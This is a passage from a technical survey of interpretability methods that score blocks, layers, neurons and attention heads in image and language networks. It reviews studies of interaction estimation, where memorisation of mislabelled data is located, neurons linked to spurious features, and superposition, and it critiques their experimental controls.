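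The same control casts doubt on some single scores. MambaVision-T's most damaging block lowered accuracy by 1.13 points, but a shuffled change of equal size lowered it by 1.29 points, so the block's rank reflects how sensitive the network is to changes at that point more than anything the block computes. This was less true of DeiT-Small, an ordinary Vision Transformer, where the difference between real and shuffled damage was on average 0.91 times as large as the real damage, compared with 0.20 in MambaVision-T. Either change could do more damage, and in DeiT-Small's first layer the shuffled change lowered accuracy by 10.1 points and the real ablation by only 1.4. Kousar and Zia ran the group and pair tests only on MambaVision, so it is still unknown how large such interactions are in a standard Vision Transformer and how much of them comes from later layers changing their contributions.

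### Estimating interactions

An analyst can measure the interactions between blocks directly. Deleting each block alone and each pair of blocks takes 79 runs for a 12-layer Vision Transformer and 137 for ResNet-50, including one run of the intact network. ResNet-50's filters form about 258 million pairs, so an analyst working with filters has to guess which ones interact.

*SPEX* (2025) searches for them with a Fourier transform. For every set of components $T$ there is a coefficient

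$$F(T) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{S}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}\,v(S)$$

and together the coefficients describe the output for every possible ablation. The two-neuron examples show what they add to ordinary scores:

| Case | $F(\{1\})$ | $F(\{2\})$ | $F(\{1,2\})$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | −1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 |
| Dependence | −1/4 | −1/4 | 1/4 |

The single-neuron coefficients are the same whether the neurons can replace each other or are both required. A linear fit over all subsets doesn't distinguish these cases either, since it gives every neuron a score of 1/2 in both. Only the sign of the pair's coefficient distinguishes them.

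There are $2^n$ coefficients, but *SPEX* relies on nearly all of them being close to zero, which lets it find the large ones without testing every combination. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) report in *ProxySPEX* that *SPEX* can handle about a thousand units, and that with 100 units it needs about 20,000 runs to find interactions among up to five of them. *ProxySPEX* needs roughly a tenth as many runs. They observed that large interactions usually come with large interactions among their subsets. For example, if words 1, 2 and 3 matter jointly, then pairs such as 1 and 2 usually matter too. Gradient-boosted decision trees learn this pattern well, so *ProxySPEX* trains them to predict the model's output from the list of surviving units and then calculates the Fourier coefficients from the trees. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the full set.

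Most of the tests by Butler and colleagues concern parts of the input. In one test, on the image-and-text model CLIP, the units were 60 to 85 image patches and words. *ProxySPEX* predicted the effect of hiding new combinations of these units better than a linear model did, and the linear model stopped improving as the number of runs grew. Butler and colleagues also applied the method to the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B and report that interactions between heads in the same layer become more important in deeper layers. They could remove more heads by accounting for interactions than by using a linear model. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) instead builds interactions into the gradient calculation. In small language models with self-repair, its corrected gradients predicted the effect of ablating three attention scores together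 better than the sum of the three separate effects did.

Butler and colleagues used up to $8n\log_2 n$ runs for $n$ units. That would be about 8,300 runs for the 144 attention heads of ViT-B/16 and 2.6 million for the filters of ResNet-50, which has far more filters than *SPEX* can handle. Both methods also remove half the units in an average run, which damages a network much more than it damages a sentence. Even with only a few hundred heads, the analyst should first check that the network still works with half of them removed.

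## Memorisation and spurious features: what layer-level and neuron-level tests found

Memorisation is a useful test case for comparing blocks with neurons, because researchers have looked for it at both levels, in one study within the same network. A network memorises a training example if it gets the example right only because it trained on it. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of research on memorisation, adopt a definition by Vitaly Feldman. With accuracy as the measure, the memorisation of example $i$ is

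$$P(\text{correct on } i \text{ after training with } i) - P(\text{correct on } i \text{ after training without } i)$$

Estimating this requires training many networks, so most experiments put wrong labels into the training data instead. If a photograph of a frog is labelled "truck" and the network predicts "truck", it has almost certainly memorised that photograph. The experiments then measure memorisation as the fraction of mislabelled images for which the network predicts the assigned wrong label.

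### The view that the last layers memorise

Two studies from 2021 supported the belief that image classifiers memorise in their last few layers. Robert Baldock and colleagues measured an image's "prediction depth", the first layer at which its nearest neighbours among the training images indicate its label. For mislabelled images, this was one of the last few layers, and they concluded that "early layers generalize while later layers memorize". Cory Stephenson and colleagues studied the geometry of the representations. Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, report that Stephenson's group saw memorisation appear abruptly in late layers, late in training, and that resetting the final layers to an earlier state undid it.

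Prediction depth shows where a label becomes readable, which may not be where the network computes it. Suppose each of twelve layers moves the mislabelled frog's representation one twelfth of the way from the frogs to the trucks. Its nearest neighbours will be frogs until about the halfway point, so prediction depth attributes nothing to the early layers, although they contributed as much as the late ones. Finding out which layers the network depends on requires an intervention.

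### Three tests on whole layers

Maini, Mozer and colleagues ran such interventions in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023). They trained ResNet-9, ResNet-50 and a small Vision Transformer on CIFAR-10, MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), usually with wrong labels on 10% of the training images. For ResNet-50 they grouped the layers by the size of their feature maps, so each unit was a stage of several residual blocks. In the Vision Transformer each unit was one encoder layer.

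The first test, gradient accounting, compares the size of the gradients that mislabelled and clean images produce in each layer's weights during training. No layer received much more gradient from the mislabelled images than from the clean ones. The mislabelled tenth of the data contributed about as much in total as the other nine tenths, and the two gradients pointed in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity below −0.75 for most of the memorisation period.

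Maini and colleagues interpret this as a conflict between the two kinds of example that affects every layer, but much of it may follow from arithmetic. They also report that the total gradient was far smaller than either part. Two vectors that nearly cancel must have nearly equal lengths and opposite directions, and this would be true of any split of the training data, such as cats against everything else. When the total is that small in every layer, no layer can stand out. Gradient accounting is therefore weak evidence about where memorisation happens.

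The second test, rewinding, is an ablation that replaces a layer's weights with its own weights from an earlier point in training. If training ran for $T$ epochs (passes through the data) and layer $l$ goes back to epoch $t$, the network's weights become

$$(\theta_1^T, \dots, \theta_{l-1}^T,\ \theta_l^t,\ \theta_{l+1}^T, \dots, \theta_d^T)$$

Until epoch 30, the networks gave fewer than 20% of the mislabelled images their assigned labels. Yet Maini and colleagues could rewind individual layers, including the final ones, to a point before epoch 30 with little loss of accuracy on those images. The layers that mattered varied with the architecture and the data. In ResNet-50, the third stage mattered most on CIFAR-10 and the fourth on MNIST. The layers that mattered for mislabelled images were largely the same as those that mattered for clean images. Stephenson's group had got the opposite result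 from rewinding the final layers, perhaps because they rewound several together, which would also remove any copies of the information in neighbouring layers.

A layer's weights might also get close to their final values before the rest of the network has memorised anything, in which case rewinding the layer would do nothing. The third test, retraining, avoids this problem. Maini and colleagues reset one layer to its random starting weights, froze the others and trained the reset layer on clean images only. For most layers, including the last few, accuracy on the mislabelled images returned to almost 100%, although the reset layer had not been trained on them. The other layers must therefore contain enough information to produce the wrong labels.

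A failure to recover would have been weaker evidence, because retraining can end in a different solution. When one layer of the MNIST network was retrained, accuracy on the mislabelled images rose above 70% and then finished below 10%. Maini and colleagues also repeated the tests on unusual images with correct labels and could retrain every layer without loss of accuracy. This result is weaker, because a network may classify some unusual images correctly without having memorised them.

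### Removing neurons until the prediction flips

In the same ResNet-9, trained on CIFAR-10, Maini and colleagues then looked for the smallest set of neurons that a single prediction depends on. Their search uses the gradient of

$$\ell(x, y) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \ell(x_k, y_k)$$

where $\ell$ is the loss, $(x, y)$ is the example under study and the sum runs over other training images. The search removes the channel that promises to raise the example's own loss most while leaving the average loss low, recalculates, and continues until the prediction changes.

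On 1,000 mislabelled and 1,000 clean images, flipping a prediction took an average of 5.1 channels for the mislabelled images and 15.7 for the clean ones. More than 90% of the mislabelled images needed fewer than ten. The channels were spread over several layers, in similar proportions for both kinds of image. The number of channels needed also helps to find labelling errors in a dataset. It separated mislabelled from clean images with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.87 and 0.93 for two established methods.

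Mislabelled images may flip after fewer removals because they have smaller margins, so the low count does not prove that about five channels store the example. If every removal lowers the margin by 0.4, an image with a margin of 1.9 flips after five removals and one with a margin of 5.9 after fifteen, even if no channel holds anything specific to either image. Maini and colleagues also found that accuracy on the remaining training images was about 10% higher after removing channels to flip mislabelled images than after doing so for clean images. But the mislabelled images needed only a third as many removals, which would do less damage anyway.

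This result is consistent with the retraining test, in which a whole layer could be replaced without loss. Retraining lets the layer relearn the general features that the rest of the network needs, while removed channels are not restored. The search can also remove channels from several layers, and so eliminate copies of the information that resetting one layer leaves intact.

### Example-tied dropout

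Ordinary dropout switches off random neurons at each training step. Maini and colleagues designed example-tied dropout, a version meant to confine memorisation to channels chosen in advance. A fixed fraction of each layer's channels, $p_{\text{gen}}$, is active for every image. Each image also activates its own small fixed set of the remaining channels during training. Patterns common to many images should end up in the shared channels, while an image's wrong label can go into channels that few other images use. After training, the method switches off all the example-specific channels.

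The table gives ResNet-9's accuracy (in %) before and after this step.

| Dataset | Clean training images | Mislabelled training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.9 → 90.8 | 99.3 → 3.1 | 79.3 → 82.7 |
| MNIST | 100 → 99.2 | 100 → 0.1 | 99.0 → 99.3 |
| SVHN | 99.9 → 95.8 | 99.6 → 1.4 | 89.5 → 89.6 |

General damage can't explain these numbers, because a broken network guessing among ten classes would match the wrong label 10% of the time, not 3%, and its test accuracy would not improve. Most of the clean CIFAR-10 images that the network no longer classified correctly were ambiguous, unusual or mislabelled, so it had probably memorised those too. Reduced capacity doesn't explain the effect either, since networks trained with standard dropout or with a similar share of their weights missing still fitted at least 99.5% of the wrong labels.

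Still, the drop from almost 100% to 3% occurred in a network built for this purpose. Maini and colleagues give $p_{\text{gen}}$ for the CIFAR-10 result as 0.4 in one table and 0.3 in another, so the step removed 60% or 70% of the channels in every layer. The experiment shows that training can confine memorisation to chosen neurons, but not that an ordinary network keeps it in a few neurons.

Later work on other kinds of model is consistent with the first claim but limits the second. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) applies a related scheme to a language model trained on short stories, some repeated many times. It reports that switching off the memorisation neurons raised the loss on the repeated stories from near zero to roughly 66% of the loss of a model that had not memorised them, so the separation was substantial but incomplete. *Finding NeMo* (2024) examines memorisation in an ordinary image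 generator. Two neurons were responsible for a product-photo template that the model reproduced for several phone-case prompts, but the most strongly memorised prompts depended on many neurons in various layers.

### What a block score would hide

Example-tied dropout divides the channels in every layer into shared and example-specific ones. Scoring whole layers could not have revealed this division, because deleting a layer removes both kinds of channel.

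Suppose that in one block the general filters respond to the mislabelled frog and lower the margin for "truck" by 3, while five memorising filters raise it by 4. If the effects add, the block scores 1. For an ordinary photograph of a truck, the same general filters might raise the margin by 3 and the memorising filters do nothing, so the block scores 3. An analyst comparing these scores would conclude that the block matters less for the memorised image, even though removing five of its filters would undo the memorisation.

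The layer-level retraining tests showed that most layers were not individually necessary. The neuron search can't show whether a layer is necessary, because it stops at the first set of channels that flips the prediction. Maini and colleagues conclude that making specific layers unlearn may not make a network forget an example.

### Early or late layers in language models

Dankers and Titov brought the mislabelling experiment to text. They trained four 12-layer language models on each of twelve classification tasks, such as recognising sentiment or hate speech, with wrong labels on 15% of the training examples. They used four methods to find the layers responsible:

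- **Retraining** resets some layers to their weights before this training and trains them on clean examples.
- **Swapping** replaces some layers with those of a twin model that trained on the original labels.
- **Forgetting gradients** measure how much each layer's weights would have to change to undo the memorisation.
- **Probing** trains a small classifier on each layer's output to distinguish mislabelled from clean examples.

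Swapping layers solves part of the problem with block scores. The replacement layers have learned the task but not the wrong labels, so the swap removes a layer's contribution to memorisation and keeps its general function. The average error on clean examples across all swaps was only 0.3%.

Dankers and Titov also checked the methods against a known answer, which few studies of this kind do. They restricted the mislabelled task to two chosen layers and tested whether each method could find them. Retraining and swapping were almost always right, while gradients and probing ranked a correct layer first only slightly more than 60% of the time. The check favours retraining and swapping because it changes the model layer by layer, as they do, but the result is still a good reason to trust them more.

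Changing a single layer rarely undid more than 15% of the memorisation. Undoing all of it required changing seven to ten of the twelve layers for two tasks that Dankers and Titov describe in detail. Early layers generally mattered more than late ones. Replacing the bottom six layers prevented the wrong answers on every task, while replacing the top six did so on only a few. Plots of the representations showed the mislabelled examples moving gradually from their original class towards the new one, starting in the first layers. In such a network, a late prediction depth would not show that the late layers did the memorising.

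Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025), in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, reached a different conclusion about passages that a model can recite word for word. They tested six GPT-Neo and Pythia models, with 1.3 to 12 billion parameters, on about 15,000 memorised passages per model family. They replaced the attention weights with the identity matrix in one block at a time, so that each token received information only from itself, and kept the MLP running. They chose this over setting the attention output to zero, which made the models produce gibberish.

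GPT-Neo-1.3B has 24 blocks, and bypassing attention in any one of about the last seven greatly reduced recitation of memorised text but hardly affected standard benchmark scores. Bypassing it in the early blocks also ended the recitation, but reduced benchmark accuracy to chance. Menta and colleagues conclude that memorisation depends mainly on attention in the later blocks, and general ability mainly on the earlier blocks.

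The evidence supports only the claim that late attention is necessary for recitation but not for the benchmarks. A model that can no longer write coherent text can't recite either, so the experiment can't show whether early blocks also store the passages. Recitation is also a more fragile measure than a multiple-choice benchmark. If a disturbance gave each token an independent 2% chance of being wrong, the model would reproduce 50 tokens in a row only 36% of the time. A change of equal size but random content, like the shuffled changes that Kousar and Zia used in MambaVision, would show how much of the loss is due to fragility. The effect also weakened as the models got larger.

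Menta and colleagues also derive an upper bound on how far a bypass can change the output of the next layer. The bound for an earlier bypass includes an extra factor for the layer above it. But a larger upper bound does not mean a larger actual effect, and the derivation treats the MLP as approximately linear.

| Study | What the network memorised | Test | Layers that mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|
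| Baldock and colleagues | Wrong labels for images | Finding where the label becomes readable | Last few |
| Maini and colleagues | Wrong labels for images | Rewinding or retraining single layers | Varied with architecture and data, usually not the last |
| Dankers and Titov | Wrong labels for text | Swapping or retraining runs of layers | Early, to a degree that varied with the task |
| Menta and colleagues | Passages of text | Bypassing attention in single blocks | Late, with the role of early blocks unclear |

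Maini and colleagues agree with Dankers and Titov that no single layer holds the memorised labels, and the two experiments are similar enough in design for this agreement to be meaningful. All the possible explanations for the remaining differences have some support, but the most direct evidence is for differences in method. Dankers and Titov applied all their methods to the same models and examples, and probing indicated a larger role for deep layers than swapping and retraining did. They also cite a 2024 study in which Niklas Stoehr and colleagues traced verbatim memorisation mainly to the lower layers of the smallest GPT-Neo model. Menta and colleagues used another method to study the same kind of memorisation in the same model family and found that attention in late layers was important, though they studied larger models.

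Where memorisation occurs also depends on the task. Dankers and Titov held the model and method constant and found that memorisation occurred in deeper layers for tasks on which the model generalised well to new data. The rank correlation between depth and generalisation was 0.54 to 0.75, depending on the measures. This may explain part of the older view, since image classifiers generalise well on the usual datasets. Architecture seems to matter less among similar language models, where the order of tasks by depth was nearly the same (an average correlation of 0.85). In Maini and colleagues' image classifiers, however, the critical layers changed with the architecture.

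### Neurons tied to minority groups

Planted labels are artificial, and two studies from 2025 look for the same effect in images that are rare but correctly labelled. In the Waterbirds dataset, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. A network can do well by using the background, a spurious feature, but will then fail on the exceptions. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the network classifies least accurately.

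In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025), You, Dai and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and switched off the one to three channels with either the largest gradients for a group of training images or the largest weights. When they selected channels by gradient, training accuracy changed by at most 2.15 points on the two majority groups and by up to 11.96 points on the minority groups. When they repeated the search within each layer, they found the critical channels in several early layers and not mainly in the last ones.

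If these channels memorise training images, removing them should affect training accuracy more than test accuracy. The table gives the change in percentage points after removing the channels with the largest weights.

| Channels removed | Landbirds on water: training | Landbirds on water: test | Waterbirds on land: training | Waterbirds on land: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.90 | 0.89 | 3.57 | 1.25 |
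| 2 | 3.07 | 2.48 | 7.15 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 1.63 | 2.17 | 10.72 | 0.31 |

The change in training accuracy is larger in five of the six comparisons, which is the best evidence in the study for memorisation, but it rests on few images. Only 56 training images show waterbirds on land, so a change of 10.72 points amounts to six images. The effect also varies erratically with the number of channels. For landbirds on water, the change in training accuracy shrinks between one channel and three, then jumps to 20.72 points with five, while for waterbirds on land it falls to 4.55.

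Memorisation also can't explain the whole problem. In training, the network correctly classified only 47.8% of the landbirds on water and 69.6% of the waterbirds on land. Its test accuracy was about 12 points lower than in training for these groups, and less than 1.5 points lower for the majority groups. That gap is consistent with some memorisation, but the network never learned more than half of the landbirds on water. Many of the rest probably had small margins, so a small disturbance anywhere in the network might flip their predictions.

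You and colleagues then tested whether counteracting these neurons in training helps. They made a copy of the network without the 0.01% of neurons with the largest gradients or weights, and fine-tuned the original so that its representations agreed with the copy's. In ResNet-50, 0.01% of the 22,720 filters would be about two. The table shows worst-group test accuracy (in %), averaged over ten runs. CelebA is a set of celebrity portraits in which hair colour is correlated with gender.

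| Network and dataset | Standard training | Fine-tuned, neurons chosen by gradient | Fine-tuned, neurons chosen by weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 64.0 | 77.3 | 80.9 |
| ViT-Small, Waterbirds | 52.7 | 69.6 | 76.5 |
| ResNet-50, CelebA | 47.0 | 57.8 | 55.6 |
| ViT-Small, CelebA | 47.2 | 56.7 | 52.8 |

The gains are large, but the procedure also adds a loss that compares the two networks and replaces the usual classification loss with squared error. With the usual classification loss, ResNet-50's gain on Waterbirds fell from 16.9 points to 7.3. You et al. removed between 0.01% and 10% of the neurons from the copy, but they report no run with a complete copy or with randomly chosen neurons removed, so we can't attribute the improvement to the critical neurons.

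Nanfack and Belilovsky (2025), in *FairDropout*, come closer to replicating Maini and colleagues. They ran the same neuron search on a ResNet-50 trained on CelebA, using 100 images of blond men, who make up about 1% of the training set, and 100 images from other groups. Predictions for the images of blond men flipped after fewer removals. In about 75% of cases, removing the channels found for one of these images raised worst-group accuracy on the test set. This goes beyond the original result because it measures the channels' effect on images that were not used to choose them.

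They also trained networks with example-tied dropout, placed after one of ResNet-50's stages. In a first trial on CelebA, worst-group test accuracy was about 45% with the example-specific channels active and about 80% with them off. Their benchmark shows smaller gains over standard training in most cases:

| Dataset | Standard training | Example-tied dropout |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 69.1 | 75.6 |
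| MetaShift (cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors) | 82.1 | 85.9 |
| Waterbirds | 57.6 | 77.8 |
| MultiNLI (relations between sentences, using BERT) | 66.4 | 70.3 |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | 68.6 | 70.6 |

On CelebA the gain is 6.5 points rather than 35, because a well-tuned standard network already reaches 69.1%. The result also depends on the settings. In one series of CelebA runs, raising the share of always-active channels from 20% to 50% lowered worst-group accuracy from 71.7% to 56.1%, well below that of standard training.

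A layer-level result from the same benchmark complicates the case for neurons. On Waterbirds, retraining only the final classifier on balanced data gave 89.0%, far better than example-tied dropout, and combining the two gave 89.9%. The earlier layers must therefore already have contained good features for recognising the birds, and part of the failure on minority groups came from how the last layer used them. An analyst could discover this by treating the last layer as a single component.

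### Were other neurons tested too?

A claim that particular neurons hold a memorised example needs a comparison with other neurons. It also matters whether the researchers chose the neurons using the same examples they measured the effect on, because almost any search will find neurons that affect the examples used in the search.

| Experiment | Comparison with other units of equal number | Same examples used to choose and to judge? |
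|---|---|---|
| Maini and colleagues, neuron search | None reported | Yes, for the number of removals |
| Maini and colleagues, example-tied dropout | None, but networks with similar limits on capacity still memorised | No, the assignment came before training |
| You and colleagues, channels with large gradients | None, only other changes to the same channels | Yes |
| You and colleagues, channels with large weights | None, only other changes to the same channels | No |
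| Nanfack and Belilovsky, neuron search | None reported | Yes for the number of removals, no for test accuracy |
| Dankers and Titov, layers | Every run of consecutive layers of the same length | No selection |
| Menta and colleagues, attention | Every other block | No selection |

You et al. include random controls, but these randomise only the values given to the chosen channels. Replacing the weights with small random numbers had much the same effect as zeroing them, while adding noise had a smaller effect. These controls show that the result doesn't depend on using zeros, but they don't show that the chosen channels differ from the rest.

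The layer-level studies did better mainly because there are so few layers. With twelve layers, a researcher can test every layer and every consecutive run, and check whether a layer that looks important stands out from all the others. There are too many sets of three channels out of 22,720 to test them all, but a random sample would be enough. For Waterbirds, an analyst could draw 1,000 random sets of three channels, matched to the chosen ones by layer and weight size, and measure how removing each set changes each group's accuracy. With 4,795 training images, this takes about 4.8 million forward passes, a twentieth of what COAR needs to score 1,000 images on ResNet-50. The analyst should also compare minority images with majority images that have equally small margins. If removing the chosen channels flips predictions equally often in both groups, those channels have no special connection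 with the minority group.

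## What finer units show inside a block: channels, attention heads and learned features

A block's score doesn't show which parts of the block produced it, so finding out requires scoring smaller units. The architecture already defines channels and attention heads, but defining learned features requires training a second model.

### Channels in ResNet-50

A channel's activation shows how strongly the channel responds to an image, but not what later layers do with the response. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) measures both together, using integrated gradients to calculate how much each channel adds to the network's highest logit at each position in the feature map. The channel's contribution is the sum over positions. Computing contributions throughout ResNet-50 for 50,000 ImageNet images took 4.1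 hours on one GPU. COAR would need five billion forward passes for the same images, because it runs each image through 100,000 ablated networks.

At each depth, the contributions of all the channels add up to the change in the logit between the baseline and the image. This requires the measured channels to carry the whole signal, including what arrives through the skip connection. The total is therefore the same after block 3 as after block 14, apart from numerical error, and the interesting information is in how it is distributed across the channels.

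Melander and colleagues measured how unevenly they divide it with the Hoyer index. For $n$ channels with contributions $c$, this is

$$\frac{\sqrt{n} - \lVert c\rVert_1/\lVert c\rVert_2}{\sqrt{n}-1}$$

where $\lVert c\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute contributions and $\lVert c\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The index is 0 if all the contributions have the same size and 1 if a single channel contributes everything. Contributions had a higher index than activations at every depth, and the index rose towards the output. Many channels therefore respond to an image without having much effect on the prediction.

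A channel's contribution to the logit can be positive or negative. A ReLU keeps activations from being negative, but a strongly active channel can still lower the logit. In early layers, channels that added a lot at some positions also subtracted a lot at others. This relationship weakened in later layers, where channels tended more towards one sign. If an early channel adds 5 to the logit along the edge of an object and subtracts 5 in the background, its total contribution is zero. An analyst needs a separate score for each position to see both effects, because even a channel score combines them.

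Melander and colleagues then looked for groups of channels that act together. They trained a small autoencoder to describe each image's positive contributions as a combination of a few recurring patterns, or modes. Many modes corresponded closely to single ImageNet classes, although the autoencoder never received class labels. For "black widow", the researchers removed the 2% of channels with the most weight in the two best-matching modes. The network largely lost the ability to recognise that class, while its accuracy on other classes hardly changed. In tests across the ImageNet classes, removing channels chosen this way did more selective damage than removing the same number chosen from patterns of activation. That comparison makes the result more convincing than most neuron-level evidence on memorisation.

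The paper's claim that a contribution is a direct causal measure is too strong. Its two ways of applying integrated gradients to hidden layers closely resemble neuron conductance and internal influence, the two baselines that predicted ablations poorly in the tests by Shah and colleagues. Contributions may rank channels well enough to disable a class but still misestimate how much removing one channel changes the model's output for a single photograph.

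### Splitting an encoder layer into heads and an MLP

In a Vision Transformer, the first step down from an encoder layer is to its attention heads and its MLP. In 2024, Gandelsman and colleagues showed how to do this for the image encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* gives their formula for the final class token, which in slightly simplified notation is

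$$z = z_0 + \sum_{l} m_l + \sum_{l}\sum_{h}\sum_{t} a_{l,h,t}$$

Here $z_0$ is the token's initial state, $m_l$ is what the MLP in layer $l$ adds, and $a_{l,h,t}$ is what head $h$ in layer $l$ adds using information from token $t$. Summing over $t$ gives the head's contribution, and summing over the heads as well gives the contribution of the whole attention step. A ViT-B/16 has 28,368 terms $a_{l,h,t}$ but only twelve attention steps. These contributions are all direct effects, so they leave out what a head changes in later layers.

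CLIP represents images and text in the same space, so researchers can describe each term in words. Gandelsman and colleagues wrote an algorithm, TextSpan, that picks from a list the descriptions that account for the most variation in a head's output. For some heads, these descriptions share a clear theme. *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) reports that layer 22 of a 24-layer CLIP model has one head for seasons, one for letters of the alphabet and one for shades of grey. If the model misclassifies a photograph of a snow-covered shop sign, a high score for layer 22 can't show which of these heads is responsible.

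Basile and colleagues also tested how much of CLIP's performance a few heads can provide. They kept the direct contributions of 5% of the heads (about 19 of 384) and set all other contributions to zero. The table gives the average accuracy (in %) over ten classification datasets for two models of this kind.

| Contributions kept | BLIP-L | OpenCLIP-L |
|---|---|---|
| All heads and MLPs | 59 | 70 |
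| All heads, no MLPs | 53 | 62 |
| 5% of heads, chosen for accuracy on the task | 61 | 73 |
| 5% of heads, chosen at random | 28 | 33 |

Nineteen well-chosen heads did slightly better than the full model, but for OpenCLIP-L the whole gain came from two datasets of digits. On handwritten digits, accuracy rose from 54% to 85%. Without those two datasets, the chosen heads would average 74% and the full model 75%. The chosen heads also received their normal input from an intact network, because the test removed only what the other components add directly to the final representation. The test shows that a few heads provide most of the information the classifier uses, but a network with only those heads would probably not work.

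Evidence from other models makes specialised heads look less typical. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* extends the method to five more Transformers, including DeiT, DINOv2 and Swin. Its algorithm works backwards from the final representation, splitting each linear sum into its terms and stopping at nonlinear operations, and it counts only direct contributions. The paper found no simple match between components and features such as colour or location. Many components encoded the same feature, especially in models trained on ImageNet. In the larger models, Swin and MaxViT, each component responded weakly to every feature, and only combinations of components encoded features well.

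The text labels are also less reliable outside CLIP, because the method must first translate each contribution into CLIP's space. The paper checked this on DeiT, which has its own ImageNet classifier, by comparing the ten class names that best described each component before and after translation. On average, only 18.5% of the names matched, which is far better than chance with 1,000 classes but too low to trust an individual label.

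To see how contributions are spread across layers, the same paper replaced each layer's direct contribution with its average, starting from the last layer. In CLIP and DINOv2, accuracy fell to zero once the last few layers' contributions had been replaced. In models trained on ImageNet, it reached zero only after more than half had been replaced, which suggests that these models store useful information redundantly. The first few layers contributed little directly in any model. For DeiT, DINO and DINOv2, the paper analysed 65 components individually, which is the number of heads and MLPs in the last five encoder layers, and combined everything earlier into one term.

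Melander and colleagues also measured how unevenly contributions are distributed across the twelve heads of a ViT-B. They summed the contributions within each head, then repeated the measurement with the same dimensions randomly assigned to twelve groups. The distribution was only slightly more uneven across the real heads than across the random groups, and the difference was small compared with the variation between images. They conclude that heads are "minimally specialized".

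This may be compatible with the results on CLIP, because a head can respond mainly to seasons while contributing no more to a typical prediction than any other head. Differences in training may also matter, because captions mention seasons and lettering, whereas an ImageNet classifier only has to distinguish 1,000 object categories. A head may also do several things. Basile and colleagues found that the single strongest pattern in a head's output explained about half its variation in early layers but only about 10% in late ones. For the letters head, descriptions of this pattern closely matched those of the whole head, but for a head labelled "scenery" they hardly matched.

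### Heads that pull in opposite directions

A layer's direct effect can be close to zero because the effects of its attention heads cancel out. In *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers*, Arnold and Gröbner (2026) studied BEiT, a Vision Transformer trained to fill in missing parts of images. They generated 10,000 pictures of a dart, a four-sided shape with a notch, and hid the notch. BEiT could either restore the notch or fill it in to make a triangle, and it generally preferred the triangle. They looked for the cause of this preference.

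BEiT predicts each missing patch from a fixed list of visual tokens, so the researchers could calculate whether a component's direct effect favours tokens for the triangle or the notch. Neither the attention steps nor the MLPs had a significant direct effect at any depth, but some individual heads did. Head 6 in layer 9 favoured the notch, while most other late heads with a clear effect favoured the triangle. Head 9 in layer 0, the first layer, consistently but weakly favoured the triangle.

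They then multiplied the output of this early head by 0.3. The predictions moved from the triangle towards the notch, and in the examples shown the notch reappeared. Because the head's direct effect was weak, most of its influence must have passed through later layers, so ranking heads by direct effect would have placed it too low. An ablation score for all of layer 0 would include that influence but combine it with the effects of the other eleven heads and the MLP.

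Arnold and Gröbner tested several heads at scales from −2 to 2 but report results for only this one. Changing any head in layer 0 might disturb an ambiguous prediction, so scaling other heads in that layer by 0.3 would be a useful comparison. The shapes are also artificial, and in photographs the preference may depend on different heads.

### Reading information from inside a layer

Researchers usually examine an encoder layer by its output, the state of the residual stream after the layer's second addition. In *Layer by layer, module by module*, Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) tested whether other points within the layer are more informative. They froze an 86-million-parameter Vision Transformer and trained linear classifiers on its internal values at eight points in every layer. On 11 datasets, they compared the best accuracy each point reached in any layer.

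The layer's output was best on only one dataset, where it tied with another point. The MLP's hidden units, measured after their activation function, were best on seven, including all five sets of corrupted images. With motion blur, for example, the hidden units reached 71.2% and the layer's output 67.8%. On easy datasets such as flowers and pets, the hidden units were the worst choice.

A larger study, *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026), tested 15 vision models on 18 datasets and averaged over the patches instead of using the class token. The hidden units were best for 64.8% of the 270 combinations of model and dataset, and the layer's output for 5.9%. The paper criticises earlier work for treating a Transformer block as "an atomic unit". The gains were modest. Using the hidden units of the last layer instead of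 its output improved accuracy in 63.7% of cases, by an average of 0.4 to 2.3 percentage points in the four 307-million-parameter models.

The activation function probably makes some distinctions easier for a linear classifier to pick up in the hidden layer, and the MLP's second matrix then compresses them. The hidden layer also gives the classifier four times as many values as the layer's output does, but width alone can't explain the result, because the values just before the activation function are equally numerous and did not have the same advantage.

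As with prediction depth, the network may not use the information readable at a given point. These results are a reason to look inside a layer, but they can't replace an ablation.

### Why neurons are not the natural last step

Dividing a block into channels or hidden units often doesn't produce parts with a single meaning, because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026) attributes this to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions and so must store them as overlapping directions.

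Suppose a network stores three features in two units. Feature A is stored as (1, 0), B as (−0.5, 0.87) and C as (−0.5, −0.87). To detect a feature, a later layer multiplies each unit's value by the matching number in that feature's pair and adds the two products. If only A is present, the result is 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, and a ReLU turns the negative results into zeros. The network can therefore tell the three features apart if they rarely occur together.

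The first unit responds to all three features, so it has no single meaning. Ablating it removes A completely and weakens B and C by a quarter. Ablating the second unit leaves A intact but makes B and C indistinguishable. Ablating either unit can't remove B alone, because B is spread over both. Subtracting B's pair of values whenever B is present would remove it alone, but the analyst must first find the three directions from the network's activations.

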